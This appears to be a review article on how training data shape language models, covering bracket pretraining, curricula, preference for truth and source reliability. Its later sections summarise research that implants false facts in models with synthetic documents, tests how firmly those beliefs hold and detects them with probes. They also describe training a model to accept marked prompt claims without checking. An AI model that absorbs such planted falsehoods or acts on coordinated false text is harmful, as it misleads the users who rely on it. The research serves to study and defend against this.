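After `([{`, a model of the nested language should give no probability to `]` or `)`, because `{` has to close first. To predict well, it must track which brackets are open and the order in which they opened, however many tokens have come in between. English subjects and verbs can nest in the same way. In "the lawyer that the man hired laughed", "man" is the subject of "hired", and that pair sits between "lawyer" and its verb, "laughed". In Swiss German, some dependencies between nouns and verbs cross instead.

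Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained GPT-2-sized models on a billion tokens of one formal language and then on Wikipedia text in English, Japanese or Basque. In all three languages, perplexity was lowest for models trained first on crossing brackets and next lowest for those trained on nested brackets. It was third lowest after a language in which every block of ten random tokens appears twice in a row, and highest after purely random tokens. Mixing 1 per cent of crossing brackets into the nested ones gave significantly lower perplexity than nested brackets alone.

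### Two conditions for a useful formal language

Every level of complexity includes formal languages that transformers cannot learn, so this ranking does not mean that a more complex language is always a better starting point. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) proposed that a useful formal language should have hierarchical structure like that of natural language, and that a transformer should be able to learn it in a way that still works on strings longer than those in training.

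They made the second condition precise using C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs work mainly by counting. If C-RASP can define a formal language, some transformer can recognise that language, and earlier work suggests that transformers trained on such languages reliably handle strings longer than those they were trained on.

Crossing brackets meet both conditions. A program can check a string by keeping one count for each bracket type, adding one for every opening bracket and subtracting one for every closing bracket. No count may fall below zero, and all must end at zero. For nested brackets of several types, the program must also compare two positions to check that the brackets that open and close at a given depth are of the same type, and C-RASP does not allow such comparisons.

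Hu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 160 million parameters first on one of four formal languages, then on 665 million tokens of C4, a collection of web text. Crossing brackets lowered the final loss the most, and the best first stage took only 500 training steps, or about 30 million tokens. Nested brackets of 64 types came second and needed about 1,000 steps. Strings that repeat themselves, such as 123123, did not lower the loss, however long the first stage was.

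The results support the hierarchy condition better than the C-RASP condition. Nested brackets of 64 types fail the C-RASP condition, yet they helped more than nested brackets of a single type, which meet both conditions (though the single-type language also has a much smaller vocabulary). None of the four languages met the C-RASP condition without being hierarchical, so the experiment could not show whether meeting the C-RASP condition is enough by itself.

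Several controls make it unlikely that just any early training would have helped as much. Models first trained on random strings ended with a higher loss than a model with no first stage. A first stage of 500 steps on extra C4 text helped less than training on crossing or nested brackets. Hu and colleagues generated imitations of the crossing language that matched its frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples but ignored its rule. All the imitations did worse than the real language, although those that matched longer sequences did better than those that matched shorter ones. Training on brackets beyond the best length made the model learn English less well afterwards.

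In the largest test, a one-billion-parameter model trained only on C4 reached its final loss after 1.63 billion tokens. A model that started with about 0.03 billion tokens of crossing brackets reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33 per cent fewer. Hu and colleagues calculate that each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English. Both runs were very short by commercial standards, so the result shows faster early learning but not whether the lead would last through a full training run.

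Hu and colleagues also tested grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain", where the model should give the grammatical sentence (here, the first) the higher probability. A first stage of training on any of the four formal languages improved average accuracy, though accuracy fell on some individual constructions. Even the repeated strings, which had not lowered the loss, improved the average, while a first stage of C4 text did not.

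### Where the network keeps what it learned

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention heads bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately.

Hu and colleagues tested whether a model trained on brackets and then on English still used the attention heads it formed in the first stage. After that stage, they searched for the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They trained the whole model on C4, then disabled the other half by fixing each head's output at its average value. The model had lower loss and better grammar with the selected heads than with a random half or the rejected half. It still did worse than the full model, so the other heads had also learned something useful. Accuracy fell more on word forms than on sentence structure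 and meaning. The test shows that the selected heads stayed important for English, but not whether they still served the same function.

To find where the useful information was stored, Jiang and colleagues transferred only some of the weights and reset the rest to random values. For natural language, the MLPs mattered more than attention. A model that kept all its weights from the first stage matched ordinary training with 55 per cent of the C4 text, while one that kept only the MLPs needed 42 per cent. For code without comments, transferring only the attention layers gave the largest gains. The natural-language result need not contradict Hu and colleagues, who disabled only attention heads and did not test the MLPs. The two teams also used different data in the first stage.

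Jiang and colleagues tested on small models whether the benefit came simply from giving the weights a better overall size before training on real text. Most of the benefit disappeared when they shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement.

### Sorting, music and proteins

Jiang and colleagues call their method procedural pretraining because simple algorithms generate the data. Besides brackets, they used tasks such as sorting a list, reversing it, removing duplicates, and merging two lists. They also used a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours.

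Different kinds of abstract data helped with different tasks. Training on brackets raised a small model's accuracy at retrieving one item from a long list from about 10 to 98 per cent. Training on the cellular automaton raised accuracy on addition with the digits in reverse order from 76 to 91 per cent. Training a model to remove duplicates raised its later accuracy at sorting from 83 to 94 per cent, but reduced its accuracy on reversed addition from 76 to 45 per cent. A bias that makes one task easier to learn can therefore make another harder.

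Merging lists, sorting and removing duplicates were the tasks that helped most with ordinary language. Training on only 2.1 million procedural tokens reduced the amount of C4 text needed by 45 per cent. The reductions for documented code and mathematics were smaller, at 33 and 14 per cent. Adding more procedural data did not reliably increase the benefit. The extra stage improved programming performance as well as loss. A 124-million-parameter code model trained with it solved some short programming problems, while an otherwise identical model solved none in up to 80 attempts at each.

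In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of sources. After the first stage, they trained GPT-2-sized models on equal amounts of English, Dutch and Mandarin from a small corpus meant to resemble what children hear and read. They measured the models' loss and their scores on tests of grammar, reading and knowledge. The table gives changes in test scores, without and with fine-tuning, relative to a model with no first stage.

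| First-stage data | Loss on later language | Change in test scores |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | much lower | +1.2 and +1.3 points |
| Piano music | lower | no clear change |
| Strings from artificial grammars | lower | no clear change |
| Cellular automata with 16 states | lower | +0.4 and +0.7 points, both uncertain |
| Cellular automata with 256 states | lower at first, then no different | no clear change |
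| Protein sequences | slightly lower | no clear change |
| Random numbers | slightly lower | −0.6 points without fine-tuning, uncertain |

The best abstract sources let a model reach the ordinary model's final loss with about 60 per cent of the tokens, a larger saving than Hu and colleagues found. The weights of the models that improved most also changed least during language training, which suggests that the first stage had moved them closer to values that work for language. But test scores barely changed, and even on tests of syntax, where brackets and grammars might help most, no source improved results by more than two points.

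The studies also had different results for natural language as a first stage. It helped less than brackets in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but far more than any abstract source in Veitsman and colleagues'. Hu and colleagues limited the first stage to 500 steps and had plenty of fresh text for the second. Veitsman and colleagues continued the first stage until the model stopped improving and had little text for the second, so additional English was probably more useful. Abstract data seem most useful in small amounts, to prepare a model for text the developer already has.

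Random tokens raised the loss in one study and slightly lowered it in the other, and neither study explains the difference. The evidence on token frequency is also mixed. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky found that a first stage with a few common tokens and many rare ones, as in real languages, improved later learning. Veitsman and colleagues found no difference between grammar data with this kind of distribution and grammar data with equally common tokens. The results may differ because Papadimitriou and Jurafsky sampled the new embeddings from the old ones, while Veitsman and colleagues initialized them from scratch.

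### Copying by content or by position

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky's repeating language may have helped less than brackets because it is too regular. Every repeated token appears exactly ten places after the original, so a model can predict it from position alone. That rule doesn't help with ordinary text, where a name may come up again after any number of words.

Transformers can also copy by content, using an attention circuit called an induction head. If a story mentions "Inspector Lund" and the word "Inspector" later appears again, the induction head finds the earlier "Inspector" and raises the probability of the token that followed it. This works at any distance and for names that were not in the training data.

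Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, worked out how the training data decide between the two kinds of copying. Each of their training sequences contains ℓ random tokens, a trigger token, an answer token, another ℓ random tokens, and the trigger again. The model has to predict the answer. With ℓ = 3 and T as the trigger, a sequence might be

a b c T x d e f T

where the correct next token is x. An induction head would find the earlier T and copy what followed it. But x is also exactly in the middle of the sequence, so a model can get the same answer by always copying the middle token. Both rules fit every training example. They disagree only if the gaps are unequal, as in

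a T x b c d e f T

where x is still correct but the middle token is c.

Each training sequence strengthens both rules a little. The positional rule consists of separate links, each from one final position to one middle position, so a sequence strengthens only the link for its own length. Copying by content uses the link from a trigger to the token after it, which is the same at every length. When ℓ takes many values, the evidence for the positional rule is spread over many links, while all the evidence for copying by content strengthens the same one.

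Kawata and colleagues measure this effect with the ratio

R = (largest value of q/ℓ) ÷ (sum of q/ℓ over all gap lengths)

where q is the probability of a gap of length ℓ. If all sequences have the same gap, R is 1. If the gap is equally likely to be any length from 10 to 19, R is 0.14, and if it ranges from 10 to 109, R is 0.04. They prove that below a certain value of R the model learns to copy by content and handles unequal gaps correctly. Above another value, it fails on some of them. Both values fall in proportion to the number of different triggers, because having more triggers also divides up the evidence for copying by content.

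No training example in this task distinguishes the two rules, but the variety of the examples determines which one the model learns. A Bayesian could explain this as a preference for simplicity, since a positional rule for a hundred lengths takes longer to specify than a rule for one. The proof, however, is about gradient descent in a very simple setting. The transformer has one layer and is trained with one large step on each of two weight matrices, and each embedding includes the identity of the previous token. An ordinary transformer typically needs two layers to form an induction head. Kawata and colleagues report a similar switch in experiments with standard training, but these also used artificial sequences.

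### A word-learning bias that did not appear

Some useful biases are more abstract than copying. When two- and three-year-olds hear a new noun for an object, they tend to extend it to other things of the same shape, rather than size or texture. They seem to have learned something about nouns in general, which lets them learn the next noun from very few examples. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether small transformers acquire this bias from ordinary next-token prediction.

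The training text consisted of sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", with invented words for shape, colour and texture. Each of 32 nouns always appeared with the same shape word, while the colour and texture words varied. Cacioli trained models with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters, in 120 runs that included seven variations on this text. In the main condition, models always preferred the right shape word to a wrong one for nouns from training. For new nouns, they did so 51 to 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance.

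The score on new nouns is weak evidence that the models lacked the bias. The test offered two shape words for a noun the model had never seen and gave no example of the noun's use, so even a model that had learned that nouns go with shapes would have had to guess which shape was correct.

Another test was fairer because it first gave the model one sentence about a new noun. The right shape word then rose from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28. It rose almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun, so the sentence seems to have made the words in it more likely, whichever noun came next. But training had never adjusted the embeddings of the new nouns, and the model represented them almost identically, so it may have been unable to tell one new noun from another.

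One variation gives better evidence that the models relied on a shortcut. Some nouns had a fixed shape word and others a fixed texture word, and the sentence pattern indicated which kind each noun was. For nouns with a fixed texture, the models chose correctly 98 to 100 per cent of the time when they saw the noun in the pattern, but only 14 to 24 per cent of the time without it. They had either linked the choice to the pattern or defaulted to shape words.

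Cacioli connects this to Kawata and colleagues' result, since text built from a few fixed sentence patterns is the kind of uniform data that favours shortcuts. The study therefore shows that next-token prediction did not produce a usable shape bias from this text, and leaves open whether more varied text would. Cacioli also cites Lake and Baroni (2023), in which transformers did acquire some human-like word-learning biases. Those models were trained through meta-learning on many small artificial languages, which directly rewarded learning new words quickly.

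### Easy text first

A milder use of order, called curriculum learning, keeps the ordinary text but sorts it from easy to hard. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models to find out when this helps. Most had half a billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens. The team ranked documents by six measures of difficulty, including length, readability, range of vocabulary and how much they could be compressed. They then compared the models' average accuracy on eight benchmarks with that of models trained on shuffled text.

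Most of the orderings helped early on. When the researchers sorted documents by range of vocabulary, the model's best score was 1.8 per cent above the best shuffled-text score, and it took 18 per cent fewer steps. When they sampled in turn from ten difficulty groups ranked by compression, the model matched the best shuffled-text score in 40 per cent fewer steps. They report an overall reduction in steps of 18 to 45 per cent, but the model with the 45 per cent reduction had reached only 99.5 per cent of the best shuffled-text score.

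The lead over random order usually shrank as training continued, and some orderings finished level with it. Sorting by readability was slower than random order at first. Sorting by perplexity gave an early lead and then lowered accuracy, probably because many of the documents that looked hardest were noisy. The most lasting gain came from using a curriculum as a warm-up. A model trained on 10 billion tokens sorted by vocabulary, then another 10 billion in random order, had accuracy 2.6 to 3.5 per cent above a model trained in random order throughout.

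The early gain comes partly from which documents the model has read and partly from their order. A model partway through an easy-to-hard sequence has not yet read the hardest and noisiest documents, which a model trained on shuffled text encounters throughout training. Zhang and colleagues took the text that some of their models had read before reaching their best scores, shuffled it, and trained new models on it. These models beat the ordinary shuffled baseline but did worse than the models that had read the same text in order.

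In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to one billion parameters on the same text, for up to 300 billion tokens, and changed only its order. The three curricula ranked text by the age at which people learn its words, by word frequency, or by the variety of its verbs. Models went through the same sequence of training phases under all the orderings analysed. In the smallest models, curricula made the weight updates less noisy and prevented a late deterioration in the output layer, but these differences were already small at 410 million parameters. Reversing the verb curriculum removed much of its accuracy advantage in a small model.

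Sorting the training data changes the mixture of text that a model sees at each point in training, even when the full dataset stays the same. The word-frequency curriculum put more code and programming questions near the beginning, medical abstracts near the middle, and web pages near the end. Some of the apparent benefit of easy text may therefore come from training on structured text first, as in the bracket experiments.

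Results also depend on how researchers define difficulty. *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (2025) studied models that predict hidden words, as RoBERTa does, and relied on human judgements of which text was simple. Adding simple text did not improve results overall, but putting it before everyday text lowered perplexity, especially on simple language. The reverse order harmed learning. Curricula that introduced harder text as the model's estimated competence grew did no better than random order.

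The order of training data can improve a model's predictions on some kinds of text while worsening them on others. In a recent training run for ZGCM-1, an open model for mathematics and web search, the developers sorted general text by the complexity of its vocabulary during a stage of almost a trillion tokens. They didn't sort code and mathematics, because complex vocabulary is a poor guide to difficulty there. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that the schedule improved the model's predictions of the unsorted code and mathematics but raised its loss on general text by 0.03 to 0.09 bits per byte. The developers accepted this because they cared most about the technical subjects.

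## Which claim a model favours when its data disagree

In the experiments on mixtures and ordering, each fact had only one answer in the training text. Web text often gives several answers to the same question, so a model trained on it has to divide its probability among them. Next-token prediction doesn't directly reward truth, because the loss depends only on which tokens come next. If a model favours true claims, the preference must come from patterns in the text, such as how often a claim appears, how predictable it is, or what kind of document contains it.

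### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models favour correct answers when wrong ones are equally common. The main dataset contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appears twice with worked steps, once solved correctly and once with an error. Krestnikov trained small transformers on this text from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge of mathematics.

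One version of the dataset contains random errors. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but a random slip in the last step might give 2x + 11. Another version applies one false rule to every problem of a given type. If the rule is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5, and the answer becomes 2x + 5. A model that has learned the false rule can predict all of these wrong answers, but it cannot predict random slips on new problems. The false rule therefore adds to the code length only once, while each random error adds to it separately. For this reason, Krestnikov expected models to favour correct answers over random errors but not over a consistent false rule.

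### Why comparing two answers misleads

Researchers usually test such preferences by counting how often the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. This test favours the correct answer whenever a problem can be answered wrongly in several ways. Suppose half of the training solutions to a problem are correct and the rest are divided equally among four errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.125. The correct answer is more probable in every comparison, although the model has no preference for truth.

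Krestnikov's alternative is to add up the probabilities of all the errors:

share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + P(error 1) + … + P(error n))

In the example, the share is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 0.5. When correct and incorrect solutions are equally common, a model that copies frequencies scores 0.5 however many errors are possible, so 0.5 is the null value, the score that indicates no preference. In the main dataset, each problem appears with only one of its possible errors, but a model that has not memorised which one will spread its probability over several. Krestnikov's program therefore lists every error the generator could have produced, an average of 12 per problem.

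The table compares the measures. Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems on which the correct solution has a lower average loss per token than the wrong one. All figures are averages over four random seeds.

| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one error in the data | Random errors: pair accuracy | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
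| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's summed share of the probability was 59.0 per cent, nine points more than it would be if the model copied the frequencies in its training data. The two pairwise measures make this advantage look three to four times as large. In smaller models, they suggest a strong preference for correct answers even where the summed share shows none.

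The low shares of the smallest models do not mean that they preferred errors, because the summed share could miss a weak preference for truth in a small model. Krestnikov also trained models on related problems with no wrong solutions, so the correct answer should have had all the probability. Its share was 99.7 per cent at 86 million parameters but only 64.1 per cent at 3.5 million, because the smallest model gave much of its probability to wrong answers it had never seen. On a second dataset made by a different generator, the correct answer was already ahead at 12 million parameters, with 57.6 per cent, and reached 59.4 per cent at 86 million.

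Correct answers had no advantage over those from a consistent false rule at any size. Their share was slightly below half because the false solutions were 0.58 characters shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent. Models trained on Wikipedia paragraphs behaved similarly when Krestnikov replaced names consistently, for example changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". They assigned the true paragraph a higher probability in 46 to 49 per cent of pairs. A pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph has only one false version.

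### Claims that Krestnikov withdrew

In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that the longer a false system's description, the more strongly a model favours the truth. One experiment that seemed to support this drew errors at random from several false rules. Going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47 to 79 per cent, but the summed share barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent, because the second rule had only split the probability of the wrong answers.

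Another experiment produced errors with a single rule, which added a number from a fixed table to the first product in a calculation. The more entries the table had, the longer the rule took to describe. As the table grew from one entry to 64, the correct answer's share against the one error in the data rose from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent at 86 million parameters, but its share against all possible errors fell from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent. Krestnikov withdrew the claim about description length, as well as the claims that correct answers do worse than chance against consistent errors and that the preference for truth appears at every model size.

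In the table experiment, models also favoured the correct answer over a consistent false rule, an exception to the main result. When the table has only one entry, the rule always adds the same number, so it is as consistent as a false rule can be. Yet the correct answer had 55.6 per cent of the probability in the largest model and 62.6 per cent in the smallest, even though the correct and false solutions were nearly the same length. This rule makes only the first multiplication wrong and leaves the other steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

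### Errors with a learnable pattern

In a further experiment, Krestnikov kept the list of possible errors fixed and changed how errors were chosen from it. Each wrong answer again came from adding a number to a product. In one condition, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten additions to use, so a model could learn to predict the error. In another, the choice was random. Krestnikov tested models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on new problems, scoring both conditions against the same list of about 17.5 errors per problem.

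The correct answer received 54.5 to 56.8 per cent of the probability when the errors were random and 43.1 to 44.7 per cent when their pattern was learnable. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was 47.6 to 49.2 per cent. Correct answers therefore lost their advantage as the errors became easier to predict.

A share below half does not show that these models favoured the false answers. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had about 65 per cent of the probability when compared only with the error that the pattern selected. The rest of the shortfall came from other errors on the list, possibly because the models were worse at the arithmetic. The two groups of models had also trained on different problems, which might have made their skill differ.

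Frequency mattered more than correctness when the errors were consistent. Models favoured the false answer in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent did. Random errors had a weaker effect. An 86-million-parameter model trained with four random errors for every correct solution gave the correct answer 36.1 per cent of the probability, compared with the 20 per cent that frequency alone would predict.

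The study is a single-author preprint, and nearly all of its evidence comes from artificial mathematics. The preference may also depend on architecture. When the errors were random, a model of about 400 million parameters built like GPT-2 assigned 51.2 per cent of the probability to the correct answer, while one of almost the same size with a newer design assigned 56.8 per cent. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which train on far more varied text. These limits do not affect the warning about pairwise tests, which follows from the arithmetic.

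### Formal style and correct spelling

Krestnikov's solutions differ only in their mathematics. Ordinary documents also differ in style and source, and these can affect which claim a model adopts. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, measured this with invented biographies like those in Gu and colleagues' experiments. They made up two conflicting sets of facts for each of 1,000 people. One set appeared in five biographies written in one style, such as newspaper articles, and the other in five written in another style, such as novels, so both sets were equally common.

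They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all these biographies for five epochs (passes through the data). They then compared the probabilities the model gave to short, plain statements of the conflicting facts. The preference score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gave the first style's version of the fact a higher probability. Each style gives only one value for each fact, so splitting probability among several false answers cannot distort the score.

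| Comparison | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspapers or novels | 63.9% |
| Newspapers or social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific reports or novels | 61.8% |
| Scientific reports or social media | 59.1% |
| Newspapers or scientific reports | 50.3% |
| Social media or novels | 50.2% |
| Good or poor spelling | 59.5% |

On average, the model favoured the two formal styles over the two informal ones and had almost no preference within either pair. The preferences varied widely by type of fact. The model favoured the newspaper claim over the novel claim for 80.1 per cent of birth dates but only 55.0 per cent of employers, and good spelling gave no advantage for university subjects. The preference for newspapers over social media was much stronger in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, at 77.3 per cent, and increased with model size across the Pythia family. Two Chinese models tested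 on translated biographies also favoured newspapers and good spelling.

The model might have favoured newspapers just because the test statements were closer to them in style. But when Li and colleagues rewrote the statements in the style of novels, the model still favoured newspapers over novels, with a score of 64.8 per cent. The preference might also arise because formal text is easier to learn, whether or not the model has learned to treat it as reliable. When the team trained on one style at a time, without conflicts, the model learned newspaper articles and scientific reports faster and answered more questions about them correctly.

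### Reversing the preference

Li and colleagues propose that models learn to favour kinds of text whose claims tend to agree with the rest of the data. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and started biographies with phrases such as "According to [newspaper name]". Since the names were new, any preference between the groups had to come from the fine-tuning data.

For some people, the data contained one biography from group A, a conflicting one from group B, and several with no named source that supported one or the other. For the rest, the data contained only the two conflicting biographies. If the model favoured group A for these people, it must have carried over something it had learned about the group.

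With five supporting biographies on each side, the preference score was close to 50 per cent, and it rose as the balance moved towards group A. At nine to one, the preference developed gradually and levelled off around the tenth epoch. The model could also learn a less obvious cue, in which both sides named the same newspaper but one side's volume numbers were below 1,000 and the other's were above.

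The same method changed the preference for newspapers over novels. Equal outside support for the two styles brought the score close to 50 per cent, and nine-to-one support for the novels reversed the preference. This supports the idea that a style gains influence when other text agrees with it. It does not show that the original preference arose this way, because Li and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning data and did not pretrain any models. Their biographies are also much more uniform than real articles and novels.

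### Learning from a source's record

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) separated learning about a source from learning its later claims. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on six questions about each of 4,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random alias, so a question about Cleopatra might read "What did xyz do?" Separate documents defined the aliases, and each document began with one of two random strings that served as source tags. In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "qwerty" is the tag.

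The experiment had two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions together with questions and answers. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, so if xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched. If one identified abc as Socrates, the answers about abc described somebody else. There were about 1,000 people for each tag.
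2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases for about 320 other people per tag, with no questions or answers. The researchers then asked it about these people.

Nothing in the second stage indicated which definitions were true, but the model's answers agreed more often with the new definitions that had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect small but significant, based on 20 runs with different random seeds. The training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict the sentences equally well, but it made more use of the reliably tagged ones when answering questions. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

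In the two-stage experiment, when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and the order reversed when they combined the two stages into one. The two-stage result is better evidence that the model learned to discount the unreliable tag than that it learned to give extra weight to the reliable one.

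The size of the effect depended on how often each tag was right. When each was right half the time, the model treated them alike. When the reliable tag was right 95 per cent of the time and the other only 5 per cent, the model absorbed the reliable tag's occasional false definitions more than the other tag's true ones, even though answers in the training data contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones.

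Krasheninnikov and colleagues examined how ordinary gradient descent could produce this behaviour. After the first stage, they compared the weight changes that a new definition would cause with those that the matching questions and answers would cause. The changes were more alike for definitions with the reliable tag, so training on such a definition also moved the model further towards the matching answers. Earlier work suggests that training with small batches encourages this kind of similarity. The effect weakened as batches grew, but the model's overall accuracy also fell, so the test does not establish the cause.

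The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with one billion parameters. The team also reproduced it in other language models, in a small transformer trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image network. But all the data were artificial, and in most experiments the sources had perfectly consistent records. It is still unclear how much models learn from the mixed records of real publications.

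### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

The experiments on style and sources introduced new facts about invented people or aliases. A harder case is a claim that contradicts something the model learned in pretraining. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained as an assistant. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

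For each fact, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. Another language model used the description to write 40,000 synthetic documents, such as academic papers, news articles and textbook passages, totalling about 20 million tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. As alternatives to fine-tuning, they stated the fact in a persuasive prompt or edited the weights directly to replace one association with another.

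A model can repeat a sentence without using it anywhere else, so Slocum and colleagues also tested whether each implanted fact affected related tasks, survived challenges, and looked like real knowledge inside the network. For the false fact that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write oven software, describe bakery safety rules, and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Both prompting and synthetic documents made models use most of the false facts in such tasks, while direct editing mostly failed.

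The researchers challenged models that had been given a false fact by either of the two methods that had worked, prompting and training on synthetic documents. They told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. They also had another model argue against the false fact over four turns of conversation. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, but those trained on synthetic documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

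The least plausible false claims were easier to dislodge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. Across the 24 claims, the probability the original model gave each false claim explained roughly 60 per cent of the variation in most measures of success, which fits the Bayesian account.

The team used probes, simple classifiers trained to separate true from false statements using the model's internal activations. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most of the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model with eight billion parameters, the team searched for any single direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. This method identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all the events dated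 after the model's original training data ended and three of the five false events dated before then. Even when a probe detects an implanted claim, that does not prove the model disbelieves it, because synthetic documents can leave other traces. These documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

Implanting one false fact in a model can have side effects. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter models on 10,000 synthetic documents about a single false fact. They looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the models' internal activations. These words rarely appeared when a model processed its implanted fact but still appeared for other false facts, so the change seemed limited to that fact. However, the same kind of training made the models worse at telling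 real people, places and things from invented ones.

### Whether models weigh evidence

A careful reader considers where a claim comes from, whether its sources are independent, and whether it conflicts with better-supported claims. The experiments with newspapers and tags show that models can learn to use information about a source. Slocum and colleagues looked for the same behaviour by rewriting their synthetic documents to attribute the false claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. These changes had no clear effect on how strongly models adopted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened adoption on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

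The results may differ because Li and colleagues, like Krasheninnikov and colleagues, gave their models a reason to distinguish between sources, which contradicted each other or differed in how often they matched the answers in the fine-tuning data. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, every source supported the same claim, and after 40,000 repetitions, credibility may have made little further difference. No experiment has tested these explanations. Consistency between documents and clear statements of the claim had much larger effects than apparent credibility.

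Repetition can also make one source look like many. All 40,000 documents about a fact came from the same description, so they were no better evidence than that description. Models usually began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents made them adopt the least plausible claims more strongly. A person who read thousands of varied articles without knowing they had a common origin might well be persuaded too. The experiment therefore shows that models are vulnerable to coordinated text, but it does not show that they would ignore a visible sign of copying.

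Claims that conflict with a model's existing knowledge give a clearer test, because the model already has information that counts against them. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and encouraged it to question its knowledge and look for contradictions. Up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently reduce its use of the false facts. In one answer about cakes, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but it still chose 450°F. The model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning.

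Tests of how deeply a model holds a fact measure persistence rather than good judgement. When Sutradhar and Roger told models that authoritative sources contradicted their answers, the models trained on documents about a single false fact were the most likely to keep asserting that fact. A high score on this test means that the model kept a false claim, so a model that held to every claim regardless of the evidence would score very well.

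Sutradhar and Roger also trained a model to accept any claim placed between special markers in its prompt. Each training document followed a marked claim and treated it as true. Most of the claims were false, and the test used false claims that had not appeared in training. Before training, the model acted on such a claim without attributing it to the prompt in 9 per cent of responses to simple questions. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000. Training data can therefore teach a way of handling claims that extends to new ones, although in this case the model learned to accept them without checking.

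## Filtering, labelling and adding text to change how a model behaves

Synthetic documents can implant a false fact in a model, so similar documents might change how it acts. Developers can also change behaviour by removing pretraining documents they don't want the model to imitate, or by keeping those documents and labelling them as unwanted.

### Removing documents

Filtering is the most direct method. A classifier scores each document, and the developer discards those that score badly. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data. They also gave the model safety training after pretraining.

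A filter can remove only what its classifier recognises, and models can pick up some traits from text that shows no visible sign of them. Filtering also removes useful material, since a page full of insults may contain facts the model could learn. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas.

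A second objection, from their own experiments, is that a model may be easier to correct later if it has seen bad text. A network typically represents a concept as a direction in its activations, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other concept's. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 if it points exactly the same way as another or exactly the opposite way. In a toy transformer with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as it appeared more often in the training data. If toxicity is rare in the data and shares a direction with something useful, suppressing toxicity will damage the useful concept too.

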